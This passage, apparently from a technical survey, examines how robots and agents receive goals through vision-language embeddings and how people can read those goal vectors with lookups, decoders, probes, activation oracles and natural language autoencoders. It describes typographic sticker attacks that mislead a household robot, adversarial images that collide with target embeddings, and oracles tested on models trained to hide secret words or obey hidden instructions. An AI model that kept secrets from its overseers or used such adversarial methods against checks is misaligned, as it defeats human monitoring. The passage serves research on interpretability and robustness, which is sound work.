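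The projection discards everything that doesn't distinguish the two sentences. This helps when lighting is irrelevant but hurts a person who cares about the lighting and didn't think to mention it. Rocamonde and colleagues could not be sure that the line captures everything relevant, and most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1. Unlike the softmax, this reward stays the same when a designer adds a new task to the agent's list, though it changes when someone rewords the baseline.

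The humanoid performed five of eight tasks in every run that a human rater checked, including kneeling and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. It knelt and did the splits only with the largest public CLIP model.

Designers can avoid a fixed similarity score in two ways, both of which researchers were already trying by 2023. One is to ask a model a question about the picture. Baumli and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to answer whether an agent had succeeded. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) uses multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, to judge whether CLIP has understood a sentence, because such models are good at simple yes/no questions about images. The paper uses these judges to evaluate CLIP, not to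 reward a robot. If a robot's designer used such a judge, the scored set would be the images for which the judge answers yes, without any rival or baseline sentence. The other way is to drop the separate score and train a policy that takes the sentence as an input. Many current robots use such a policy.

### What the sentence vector loses

Many systems still compare sentence vectors with image vectors, for instance to find the object a person has named. This comparison can only capture distinctions that the vectors encode, and tests show that they barely encode some common ones.

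**Negation.** Alshehri and colleagues ranked photographs by their CLIP similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object. CLIP could detect the object, but the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a picture without the object outscored a picture with it only 11.2% of the time. An agent that used CLIP similarity to pursue the goal "no cups on the table" would therefore tend to prefer a table with cups.

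One analysis traced the problem to the way the score combines objects. It split the vector of a sentence about two objects into a part built from the vectors of the separate objects and a remainder, which carries words such as "not". The object part dominates the score, so the score is close to the average of the scores for the two objects. Suppose the goal is "an umbrella and no person". A picture of an umbrella alone scores 0.28 for "umbrella" and 0.18 for "person", which average 0.23. A picture of a person with an umbrella scores 0.28 and 0.26, which average 0.27, so it scores higher even though the goal excludes people.

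The remainder encodes the "not", but too weakly. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the remainder, the share of correct comparisons for "no X" rose from 12% to about 66%. Sammani and colleagues found a direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to negation, and used it to steer the model without retraining. Amplification doesn't help with "neither A nor B", however, because the remainder points in the wrong direction.

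Newer models have not solved this. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a test in which a model picks the correct caption out of four. Most image-text models scored near the chance level of 25%, and the best reached 39%. Alshehri and colleagues measured 27.2% for SigLIP 2 on the same kind of test.

Training on captions with negation raised one CLIP model's multiple-choice score from 39.3% to 54.5%, but the model still ranked pictures for "no X" correctly only 12.7% of the time. The multiple-choice test compares different sentences against one picture. The ranking test is the better guide to how a sentence would work as a goal, because an agent would also have to compare different pictures against one sentence.

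Encoders trained on images and captions handle negation poorly, partly because of their training data. Negation appears in at most 0.7% of the captions, according to work cited in *Not Just What's There* (2026), and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that these captions often don't match their images. Encoders trained only on text have a similar weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of them fail to place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that text encoders are insensitive to negation and to opposites because they learn what words mean from the words around them.

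Alshehri and colleagues' remedy changes the scoring rule but not the encoders. A language model first lists the objects in the sentence and marks which ones should be absent. The system scores each object separately, converts the score to a probability p, and uses 1 − p for an object that should be absent. It then combines the results according to the "and" or "or" in the sentence. With this rule, SigLIP 2 rose from 27.2% to 65.2% on the four-way test. A person can also read the list of wanted and unwanted objects before the agent moves. The rule still depends on recognising each object. On Alshehri and colleagues' logic test, accuracy with CLIP was 90.4% for easily recognised objects and 76.0% for hard-to-recognise ones.

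Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one word at a time in captions and compared the CLIP text vectors of the original and changed versions. Their cosine similarity was 0.992 after changing a spatial word, such as "on" to "beneath", and 0.943 after changing a colour word.

A high similarity doesn't prove that the information is gone, so they trained a probe to identify the spatial word from the sentence vector and tested it on the edited captions. Its accuracy was only 7 percentage points above chance, compared with 37 points when it was given a count of each word in the caption instead. For colours, the two figures were 31 and 33. The spatial word could be identified almost perfectly from the vector at its own token, so CLIP loses the relation when it condenses the whole caption into one vector.

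Garg and Shani's captions had up to five sentences, which makes the task harder than a robot command would. With a single sentence, CLIP kept about half of the spatial information in the word counts. It also kept little information about word order. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", a probe could tell the original from the swapped version 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that may overstate CLIP's sensitivity to order, because cats on mats are more plausible than mats on cats, and the probe could use that difference.

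Spatial words can also fail because of how images are matched to sentences. In *Discarded or Unreachable*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten image-text encoders, including SigLIP 2, on clean photographs of two objects. They checked whether each encoder matched a caption containing "left" or "right" more closely to the correct image than to its mirror image. All ten performed at chance. Yet a probe on half the difference between a photograph's vector and its mirror image's vector told left from right in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the encoder.

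They then searched a million candidate captions for a better one. For nine of the ten encoders, no caption pair did much better than chance on new photographs, and for the tenth, the best pair was right about 68% of the time. In Abel and Ho's terms for languages of goals, the image vectors record which object is on the left, but the candidate captions include almost no expression for it. A person could set such a goal more reliably with a photograph than with a sentence.

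Even the probe failed on cluttered photographs, so the image's single vector had lost the relation as well, but the vectors for separate patches of the image still contained it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou computed the objects' relative positions from the patches and added them to the score, which raised left/right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% in a search over 118,287 images.

Image encoders can also treat a written word as the object it names. A box with "cup" written on it gets a vector close to that of the sentence "a cup", so the scored set for "a cup" includes some boxes. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark in which handwritten words lowered the accuracy of 99 image-text models by an average of 26 percentage points.

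In their own experiment, a simulated household robot had to fetch a named object, and they placed stickers bearing that object's name in the scene. The robot's original object detector doesn't compare images with text in a shared space, so they added a CLIP classifier that could overrule it, as a stand-in for robots that rely on CLIP. Among the 59 episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the stickers and not to the robot's other weaknesses, the stickers misled the robot in 67.8%. The wrong label stayed in the robot's map of the room after the sticker had left the camera's view, and in some runs the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

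Iranmanesh and Liu write that two earlier defences reduce such errors but do not eliminate them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes another defence, which suppresses the parts of CLIP responsible for them while the model is running.

### Policies that take the sentence directly

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a model already trained on images and text. It takes an instruction and camera images and outputs movements, without computing a similarity between the instruction and the images. It therefore has a reached set but no scored set in the earlier sense.

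A similarity of 0.992 between two sentence vectors matters less for such a policy, because training can teach it to respond strongly to a small difference. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions*, edited the instructions for two current models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and measured the effect on the predicted movements. In GR00T N1.7, swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects of any edit, although it hardly changed the pattern of similarities among the model's internal vectors. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene had about as little effect as replacing it with a synonym. They compared all predictions with the original demonstration, so the results show that direction words influence the movement but not that the robot would go the right way.

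The wording of a goal also affects how often a model achieves it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, gave π0.5 differently worded instructions for the same 120 simulated tasks. The model succeeded 38.0% of the time with fully explicit commands, 33.5% with sentences that described the desired result, such as "The banana should be in the bowl", and 22.8% with sentences that gave only the person's intention, such as "I want to clear the table".

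A description of the result comes close to stating the intended set of world states, and using one lowered the policy's performance by only 4.5 points. A statement of intention leaves the policy to work out which states the person would accept. People leave more for the reader to infer as tasks get longer. When 50 participants wrote instructions for another person, they spelled out every step of single-step tasks but only about a fifth of the steps in tasks with three or more.

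An unclear instruction is a different problem from a policy that ignores its instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds on about half of simulated tasks when the instruction is blank, which suggests that it ignores its instruction.

### A vector or words between the parts of a robot

Large models that interpret language are too slow to control a hand directly, so some robots pair one with a fast policy that moves the body. The designers must choose what the model sends to the policy.

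In the humanoid robots made by the company Figure, a model with 7 billion parameters turns camera images and a spoken or written command into a single continuous latent vector seven to nine times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. A policy with 80 million parameters uses the latest vector and its own camera input to control the upper body 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends this to the whole body and adds a third network, which runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. It describes the slowest network's output as "latent goals". Figure shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run with 61 actions.

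*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a high-level model that takes in a person's request and camera images and writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A low-level policy, π0, carries it out. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately when the person speaks. If the robot is clearing a table and someone says "that's not trash" about a bowl, the next command can be to put the bowl back.

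A vector can carry far more information than a command in words. Figure doesn't give the length of its vector, but if it has 512 numbers of 16 bits each and changes eight times a second, it could carry up to about 65,000 bits per second. A command of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 250,000, sent once a second, carries at most about 140. The real vector may use little of its capacity. The extra capacity could hold details that are awkward to put into words, such as the angle at which to approach a handle.

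The vector also lets Figure train both networks together, so an error in the robot's movements adjusts the fast policy and, through the vector, the slow model. The slow model can learn to send whatever helps this particular policy move correctly. Shi and colleagues train their two models separately and list this as a limitation, because each model learns about the other's abilities only through the training examples. Figure reports no comparison with a version that passes words, so it is unknown how much the vector helps the robot.

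A supervisor of Helix can read the command and watch the robot, but the goal that links the command to the robot's behavior is a list of numbers that can change several times a second. The fast policy also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which is easier to read and which Helix uses to determine when to stop. The company could hold a vector fixed, show the policy many scenes, and record this estimate to find out which states the policy treats as finished for that vector.

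Supervisors, and researchers looking for the cause of a failure, can read each command that Hi Robot's high-level model writes. A human evaluator judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene, separately from whether the robot made progress. When GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, replaced the high-level model, it produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", which a reader could recognise as wrong before the arm moved. When an expert typed the commands, the low-level policy carried them out almost without error, so most failures came from choosing the command. For policies without a written command, the evaluator had to guess the robot's goal from its movements.

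Short commands can also improve the robot's performance. Xu and Wu found that a related policy, π0-FAST, succeeded on 8.2% of multi-step tasks when it received all the steps at once and on 19.5% when it received them one at a time.

In Hi Robot, the high-level model issues commands in words, but the low-level policy converts each command into vectors, and the words don't show what it does with them. Someone who reads "pick up the cup" in the log knows which command the high-level model issued, but would still have to test the robot with a second cup, a cup behind a plate or a box labelled "cup" to find out which objects the low-level policy picks up in response.

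## Turning a goal vector back into pictures or words

A person can read the commands in Hi Robot's log, but each of RoboJEPA's goals is half a million numbers that a supervisor has to translate. The inverse formula can translate vectors that encode reward functions. When a vector comes from a picture or another network, people have to look up similar recorded scenes, turn the vector into an image, measure particular quantities, or have a language model describe it.

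### Looking up the nearest recorded states

Anyone who has the agent's encoder, its scoring rule and a library of recordings can do the following:

1. Encode every picture in the library.
2. Score each one against the goal vector with the agent's own rule.
3. Lay out the best 20 or so and note what they share and what varies.

These are real scenes that the agent scores highly, so they are a sample of the scored set. Using a different distance in step 2 may rank the pictures differently and give a sample of some other set.

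Suppose a library for the mug world contains a picture of every combination of mug positions 2 to 4, arm positions 2 to 4, and lamp on or off. With the goal vector (4, 6) and a tolerance of 2.5, six of the 18 pictures count as success. The arm is at 2 in all six, the mug is anywhere from 2 to 4, and the lamp is on in half. From these, a person can correctly conclude that the arm's position matters more than the mug's and that the lamp doesn't matter.

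But suppose the library contains only recordings of the arm carrying the mug, with the mug always two units ahead. Every picture that counts as success then shows the mug at about 4. The agent would also accept the mug at 2 with the arm at 2, but nobody recorded that state, so the person wrongly concludes that the mug has to be at about 4. Demonstrations often have this fault, because the arm and the object move together in a successful run.

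Searching a library for the picture nearest a goal vector always returns one, however poor the match. In LeWorldModel, the vectors of unrelated scenes are about 20 apart. If the nearest picture is 18 away from the goal vector, the 20 nearest pictures are close to a random selection.

For some agents the lookup matches the reward exactly. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BeJEPA*, trained a humanoid controller whose goal vector is the encoding of a target posture, position and heading. Its reward for a state s is

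r(s) = d − ½‖E(s) − z_g‖²

where E is the encoder and d is the length of the vector, so the nearest recorded states are also the ones that earn the highest reward at that moment. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, similar postures tended to lie close together, which suggests that a lookup would return recognisable poses. However, they drew the map with every body at the same spot and facing the same way. When position and heading vary as well, a near neighbour could match the place and miss the posture.

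### Decoding the vector into an image

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a decoder to show its agent's intermediate goals as images. The agent, Director, has a world model that compresses camera images into vectors of 1,024 numbers and learns to rebuild the images from them. Every eight steps, a high-level policy called the manager picks a new goal. Learning to choose all 1,024 numbers directly would be hard, so the manager picks a code of eight symbols with eight options each, and another network expands the code into a full goal vector. A low-level policy called the worker then tries to reach that goal.

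The goal vector lies in the same space as the encoded camera images, so the image decoder can turn it into a picture too. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find an object in a maze using its own camera. The decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object, then the brown wall behind the object. A person can follow the route from these pictures. But someone who saw only the last one might think the robot's task was to reach the brown wall, when the manager chose that goal because heading for the wall made the robot step onto the object.

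The picture doesn't show how the worker scores a state, either. For a goal vector g and a state vector s, the worker's reward is

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s

Suppose g has length 1. A state vector that points in the same direction but is half as long earns 0.5. A state vector of length 1 that points 53 degrees away from g earns 0.6, so the worker scores higher by reaching it. Decoding g would produce the same picture under any other scoring rule.

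Decoders also fill in details that the encoder dropped. If training minimises the squared error in each pixel, the best picture for a given vector is the average of the training images that share that vector. The mug world's encoder ignores the lamp. If the lamp was on in 90% of the training images, whatever the positions of the mug and arm, this decoder draws it at 90% of full brightness for every goal, including goals made from a picture with the lamp off. A decoder that generates one plausible image at a time would draw a sharp picture, with the lamp on nine times out of ten. Either picture could make a lit lamp seem part of the goal, but the vector contains no information about the lamp.

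If a detail changes across images drawn from the same vector, the vector leaves that detail open. Here, that would be the lamp. But all these images show states with the same vector, at distance 0 from the goal. The agent also accepts the mug at 2, which has a different vector, so none of the images would show it. Finding the limits of what the agent accepts requires the lookup or direct measurements of the score.

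A person can at least check a decoded picture by encoding it again and measuring its distance to the goal vector. The agent would accept the scene in the picture if that distance is within the tolerance, and reject it otherwise.

Director's world model came with a decoder, but an encoder such as RoboJEPA's learns by predicting vectors and never rebuilds an image. Yan and colleagues explain that this kind of training encourages an encoder to keep predictable structure and drop unpredictable detail. Getting pictures from its vectors requires training a decoder afterwards with the encoder fixed, and that decoder must fill in the dropped detail from its own training images. The vector's length doesn't show how much was dropped. RoboJEPA's vector for a 240 by 320 colour image has more than twice as many numbers as the image's 230,400, so it has room for every detail, but nothing in training requires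 the encoder to use that room. LeWorldModel's vector has only 192 numbers, too few to hold a whole photograph.

An older system, Latplan, has more readable goals. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, trained an encoder that turns an image into on/off symbols, 200 of them in one example. The goal becomes a list such as "symbol 3 on, symbol 7 off", and a standard planning program searches for actions that make every listed symbol match. This rule has no weights or tolerance to work out. But the symbols have no names, so a person can easily read the goal's syntax, in Abel and Ho's terms, but not its semantics. The person still depends on the decoder, which shows the plan as a series of pictures.

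### Measuring named quantities with a probe

A person can read a goal vector with a probe by fitting the probe to recorded states, checking its error on held-out states, and then applying it to the goal vector. The result is a number in the units of the measured quantity, with a typical error, such as "mug at 4.0, give or take 0.3". This method gives no information about quantities the person didn't think to measure.

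A probe can accurately predict a feature that the encoder ignores. Suppose that in the recordings people switched the lamp on whenever the mug was past position 3. A probe could then predict almost perfectly whether the lamp was on from the mug's position, even if the encoder ignored the lamp. Testing the probe on pictures where the mug is past position 3 and the lamp is off would expose the error.

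A decoder that is accurate on every photograph can still be wrong about a goal vector, because goal vectors don't always come from photographs. For example, if one goal puts the mug at position 1 and another puts it at position 7, a linear probe reads the average of their vectors as "mug at 4", which neither goal specified. Meta Motivo's vectors for motions are averages of this kind.

Yan and colleagues found that linear probes recovered body velocity and pelvis height better from BeJEPA's vectors than from a rival model's, and position and heading about equally well from both. They point out that a low probe score doesn't rule out recovering the quantity nonlinearly.

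Earlier experiments showed that even an accurate probe may find information that the agent's score ignores. One version of BeJEPA avoids this problem by including the probes' readings in the score, so they describe part of what the planner optimises. When the robot has to follow a movement precisely, the planner adds errors in position, heading and wrist pose, as read from the vector by the probes, to the distance between vectors.

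### Asking a language model about a vector

Pictures and probes are poor at expressing a goal such as "keep the user from guessing the word". Researchers who study language models have a similar problem, because a language model computes with vectors, called activations, that it produces for each piece of text. Two recent kinds of tool translate activations into words.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as an extra input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built prompts that contain placeholder characters followed by a question, such as whether the text had a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's processing, they add the activation v to the oracle's own vector h:

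h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle's training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, others were yes-or-no questions, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

They then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On another task, in which a model obeyed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

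Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles often give answers so vague that they can't be wrong, and invent details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the activation, which the oracles learned to reconstruct in training. A companion post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, classified 49.4% of answers across 77 questions as generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data that an oracle can't fit by paraphrasing nearby text, and reports modest reductions in both vagueness and invented details.

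### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn to reduce

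L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which introduces the work to a wider audience, explains that nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so a good description is one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance among activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80% after the full training.

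The descriptions contain real information. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its activation already mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to write. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, about the writers of various texts, including their age group and native language. The model usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts themselves.

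The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements are more often true when they concern the general theme or recur in the descriptions of neighbouring activations. They advise reading for themes and checking any finding with another method.

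In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved.

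They also prove that rewarding a description for how well it helps rebuild a single vector can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the best possible reconstruction. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for helping to remove noise added to the activation. According to the abstract, this keeps most of the gain in usefulness and limits the growth in unsupported statements.

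Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of the model and a weighted average of earlier ones, then rewarded true statements and penalised false ones for a short final stretch of training. Accuracy rose substantially, though the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. Penalising false statements throughout training made the descriptions vague. With longer training, the descriptions became worse at conveying a book's historical period even while the reconstructions kept improving.

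### Descriptions that identify a vector without explaining it

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a 2026 post about a similar pair of models, Chalnev took 1,000 activations, described each one, and rebuilt a vector from the description. The original was the nearest of the 1,000 to the rebuilt vector 95.7% of the time. Chalnev notes that this mostly confirms that the two models work together, and is only weak evidence that the descriptions are good. Each description compresses a long vector into 128 tokens and loses a lot of information, so Chalnev recommends a probe to anyone who knows in advance what they want to ask.

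Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference on one of the released autoencoders. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each candidate description, and the candidate whose vector came closest to the real activation won. The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was the same description with a single statement made false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the original won only 60.2% of comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this is compatible with guessing.

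Changing one word of a description moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. A rival description containing a false statement still picked out its own activation from 40 as reliably as the original did, so a high score in a test like Chalnev's can't show that every statement is true. The judge in this experiment could also see the real activation, which a human reader of the description never does. The experiment covered only statements that could be checked against the conversation, and it assumed the original descriptions were true.

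Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, without experiments, that a description can identify a vector without explaining it. In the description "active on words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news", the first half may be enough to find the vector. The second half is about what the vector does, but it improves the reconstruction score only if its words happen to move the rebuilt vector closer to the original. A false account in similar words would score as well. They recommend printing the two kinds of statement separately and treating explanations as hypotheses until somebody changes the activation and observes the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run such checks in several cases, so the objection applies to relying on reconstruction alone.

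A description can be accurate enough to rebuild a goal vector without showing how the agent scores states. For example, "the mug is on the upper shelf and the arm is parked on the left" could describe a goal vector very well, and a reconstructor could rebuild the vector from it. But an accurate reconstruction would be no evidence that the arm's position doesn't matter to the agent's scoring.

### From language models to agents' goals

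Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders read the activations of language models. None of the studies described here applied them to the goal vector of a robot or any other agent that receives its goal as a separate input. The closest study is *PRISM* (2026), which defines the task of listing a language model's instructions, prohibitions and subgoals from the activations it produces while writing, without access to the prompt.

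Helix's vector would be a natural candidate for a describer because it comes from a model that reads text and images, but the describer would have to be trained on examples of such vectors. A describer trained on one kind of vector can be worse on another. *VERS* (2026) reports that an autoencoder reconstructs a small language model's activations much less accurately on reasoning than on web pages and chat.

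The existing tools would also need to change, because both kinds rescale every vector to a standard length. In the mug world, (4, 6) means the mug is at 4 and the arm is at 2, while (2, 3) means the mug is at 2 and the arm is at 1. These vectors point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical, and a describer would give both goals the same descriptions.

Verbal descriptions may have a use that pictures can't serve. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated descriptions of sums and differences of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected answer, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. If this worked for goal vectors, an operator could ask for a description of how today's goal differs from yesterday's,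 or check a vector that combines a place to reach with a place to avoid.

### Predicting which of two states scores higher

A person who understands a goal vector should be able to predict what the agent will prefer. This gives a test that works for a decoded picture, a set of probe readings or a paragraph of text:

1. Choose a goal vector and produce the reading.
2. Choose two states, photograph them, and compute the agent's score for each with its own encoder and rule.
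3. Show a person the reading and the two states, but not the scores, and ask which state the agent scores higher.
4. Repeat with many pairs and many goal vectors, and compare the share of correct answers with the 50% that guessing would give.

Someone guessing gets 60 or more of 100 pairs right less than 3% of the time. With 35 pairs, chance alone moves the result by about 8 percentage points either way, so 60% would be weak evidence of anything better than guessing. Many pairs from a single goal vector aren't independent evidence, because one misreading of that vector can affect them all.

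The choice of pairs matters more. In the mug world, suppose the decoded picture is perfect and shows the mug at 4 and the arm at 2. The person assumes that the agent prefers whichever state has the mug closer to 4. Take mug errors of 0, 1 or 2 units and arm errors of 0, 1 or 2 units, and all 27 pairs of states that have different mug errors:

| In the state with the better mug position, the arm is | Pairs | Correct predictions |
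|---|---|---|
| equally far from its place in the picture | 9 | 9 |
| closer to its place | 9 | 9 |
| farther from its place | 9 | 0 |

The person scores 67%, which is better than guessing, but misses every pair in which the mug favors one state and the arm favors the other. An average over all 27 pairs would hide this. The test should therefore include some pairs in which two factors favor different states, and some that differ in only one detail, as Denamganaï's rivals do. Two states that differ only in the lamp get equal scores, so the person should also be able to answer "no difference".

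Beating chance is also not enough, because a person who knows only that the robot moves mugs could score above 50% without any reading. Lek and colleagues control for this kind of guessing by comparing the judge's answers when given the right description with its answers when given the description of a closely related text. In their example, the text "Alice lent Bob a book" is paired with "Bob lent Alice a book", so a description that mentions only a loan does not improve the score. For goals, a second group could get the reading of a similar goal vector, such as the mug one shelf lower, and only the difference between the groups would be evidence for the reading. Lek and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which would make it practical to test thousands of pairs, although its hit rate may not match a person's.

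Neuroscientists used a related test in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026). A language model describes the images that a neuron in a monkey's visual system responds to. The researchers then generate new images and compare the responses with the predictions of a computer model of the neuron. A wrong description could fail this test because it must hold for images that weren't used to write it.

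Bazzani and Mossing cite work in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a language model's behaviour. For a goal made from a photograph, the equivalent test compares the decoded picture with the photograph. If people predict the agent's preferences as well from the photograph as from the decoded picture, the decoder has not improved the prediction.

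In the mug world, neither picture would be enough for a person to get all 27 pairs right. But if someone measures the scores and adds a sentence to the reading saying that the agent treats one unit of arm error like three units of mug error, a person can get them all right.

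## Searching for wrong states that match the goal vector

In the mug world, a person can check every kind of state, but with a real camera, people check only the recorded scenes and the changes they happen to think of. States that nobody looked at may also score well. Suppose one plan in 1,000 ends in a state that scores well but is wrong. Someone who inspects the outcomes of 100 random plans has about a 90% chance of seeing no such state, and could easily conclude that the goal vector means what it seems to mean. To find rare errors, people have to search for inputs that match the vector but that a person would reject.

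A wrong state that matches the goal vector is a collision. LeWorldModel's encoder turns an image of about 1.2 million bits into a vector of about 6,000 bits, so vast numbers of possible images must share a vector. But nearly all possible images are random noise, so we can't tell from this count whether any of the matches is a scene that a robot could meet.

Two nearly identical images can also have vectors that lie far apart, which removes correct states from the scored set, whereas collisions add wrong ones. Bhosikar and colleagues found this by accident on a task with a two-joint arm, when their software drew the chequered floor in a slightly different position from the one in the training data. The arm was in the same pose, but the vector moved by 223 in squared distance, more than the 193 that a 23-degree arm movement causes. Using the redrawn image as the goal cut success from 56% to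 between 27% and 30%.

### What the searches found

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, produced both faults at once. They worked mainly with ImageBind, a model built on CLIP, and made changes to a photograph that moved its vector towards the vector of an unrelated photograph. People could not see the changes. But the photograph's vector was now far from the original's and almost the same as the unrelated one's, and the unmodified ImageBind put both photographs in the same class. The procedure worked on every image they tried. They explain it with a linear approximation:

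f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + JΔ

where x is the image, Δ is a change to its pixels, and J records how strongly each number in the vector responds to each pixel. If there are more pixels than numbers in the vector, many changes have JΔ = 0 and leave the vector where it was, even if a person could see them plainly. In a few other directions, a tiny change moves the vector a long way.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. They called the result a model metamer. Volunteers then sorted the metamers into 16 object categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of ten vision networks. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks still recognised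 them. Networks for hearing and networks trained without labels gave similar results.

A metamer made at an encoder's last stage has almost the same vector as the natural image it was made to match. A decoder trained on photographs would never have produced the metamer, because it turns a vector into something like a photograph. Feather and colleagues started their search from noise so that it would not favour any kind of object. The metamer and the decoder's picture both match the vector, so which one a person sees depends partly on the method used to find it.

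Newer encoders have the same weakness. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a blank white image and tried 50,000 random changes to single colour values, keeping each one that raised the similarity to a target. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the target was a sentence such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". The finished image matched its own sentence better than 999 others in 94.1% of cases. Its average similarity to the sentence was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same thing. Fewer than 0.3% of the colour values had changed, so a person sees a white image with a few coloured dots.

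The search also worked on DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The target was the average vector of 50 photographs of one class, and the dotted image matched that class best in 85.8% of cases. The same number of randomly placed dots did no better than chance, so someone who tested the encoders on random dots would have found nothing wrong.

Gupta and colleagues then blended each dotted image gradually into a real photograph of its target. The similarity often fell sharply before it recovered near the photograph. The images that match a target therefore don't form one region around its photographs. The one-factor test starts at the goal scene and moves outwards, so it could map the region around the goal correctly and still miss a separate patch elsewhere. You and colleagues found such patches of good scores in TwoRoom only because they could compute the score everywhere.

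Some collisions happen before the encoder runs. Most systems shrink the camera image first, often in ways that lose differences between images. If a program averages neighbouring pixels, for example, a pair with values 100 and 200 becomes 150, and so does a pair with values 150 and 150. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this to construct pairs of images that have different correct answers to the same question but are bit-for-bit identical after resizing. They succeeded for 17 of 20 resizing set-ups. The model gave both images the same score in all 18 pairs they scored, and no later processing could have separated them because the resized images were identical. People who compare a goal image with another scene should therefore view both at the size the encoder receives.

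Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that if two inputs differ at all after resizing, some network could tell them apart. A planner with a fixed distance rule can't distinguish a state from the goal when their vectors are within its tolerance, so for working out which state the goal denotes, a match within that tolerance is as bad as an exact one.

### Which matches matter for reading a goal

Matches between wrong inputs and a goal vector can arise in three situations:

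- **An altered image that no camera would produce**, such as a white canvas with dots. No arrangement of the world looks like this, so it isn't a world state and can't belong to the scored set.
- **A real scene that matches by accident.** In the mug world, the state with the lamp off matches a goal picture taken with the lamp on. The arm can't reach the switch, so this state comes about only if somebody else turns the lamp off.
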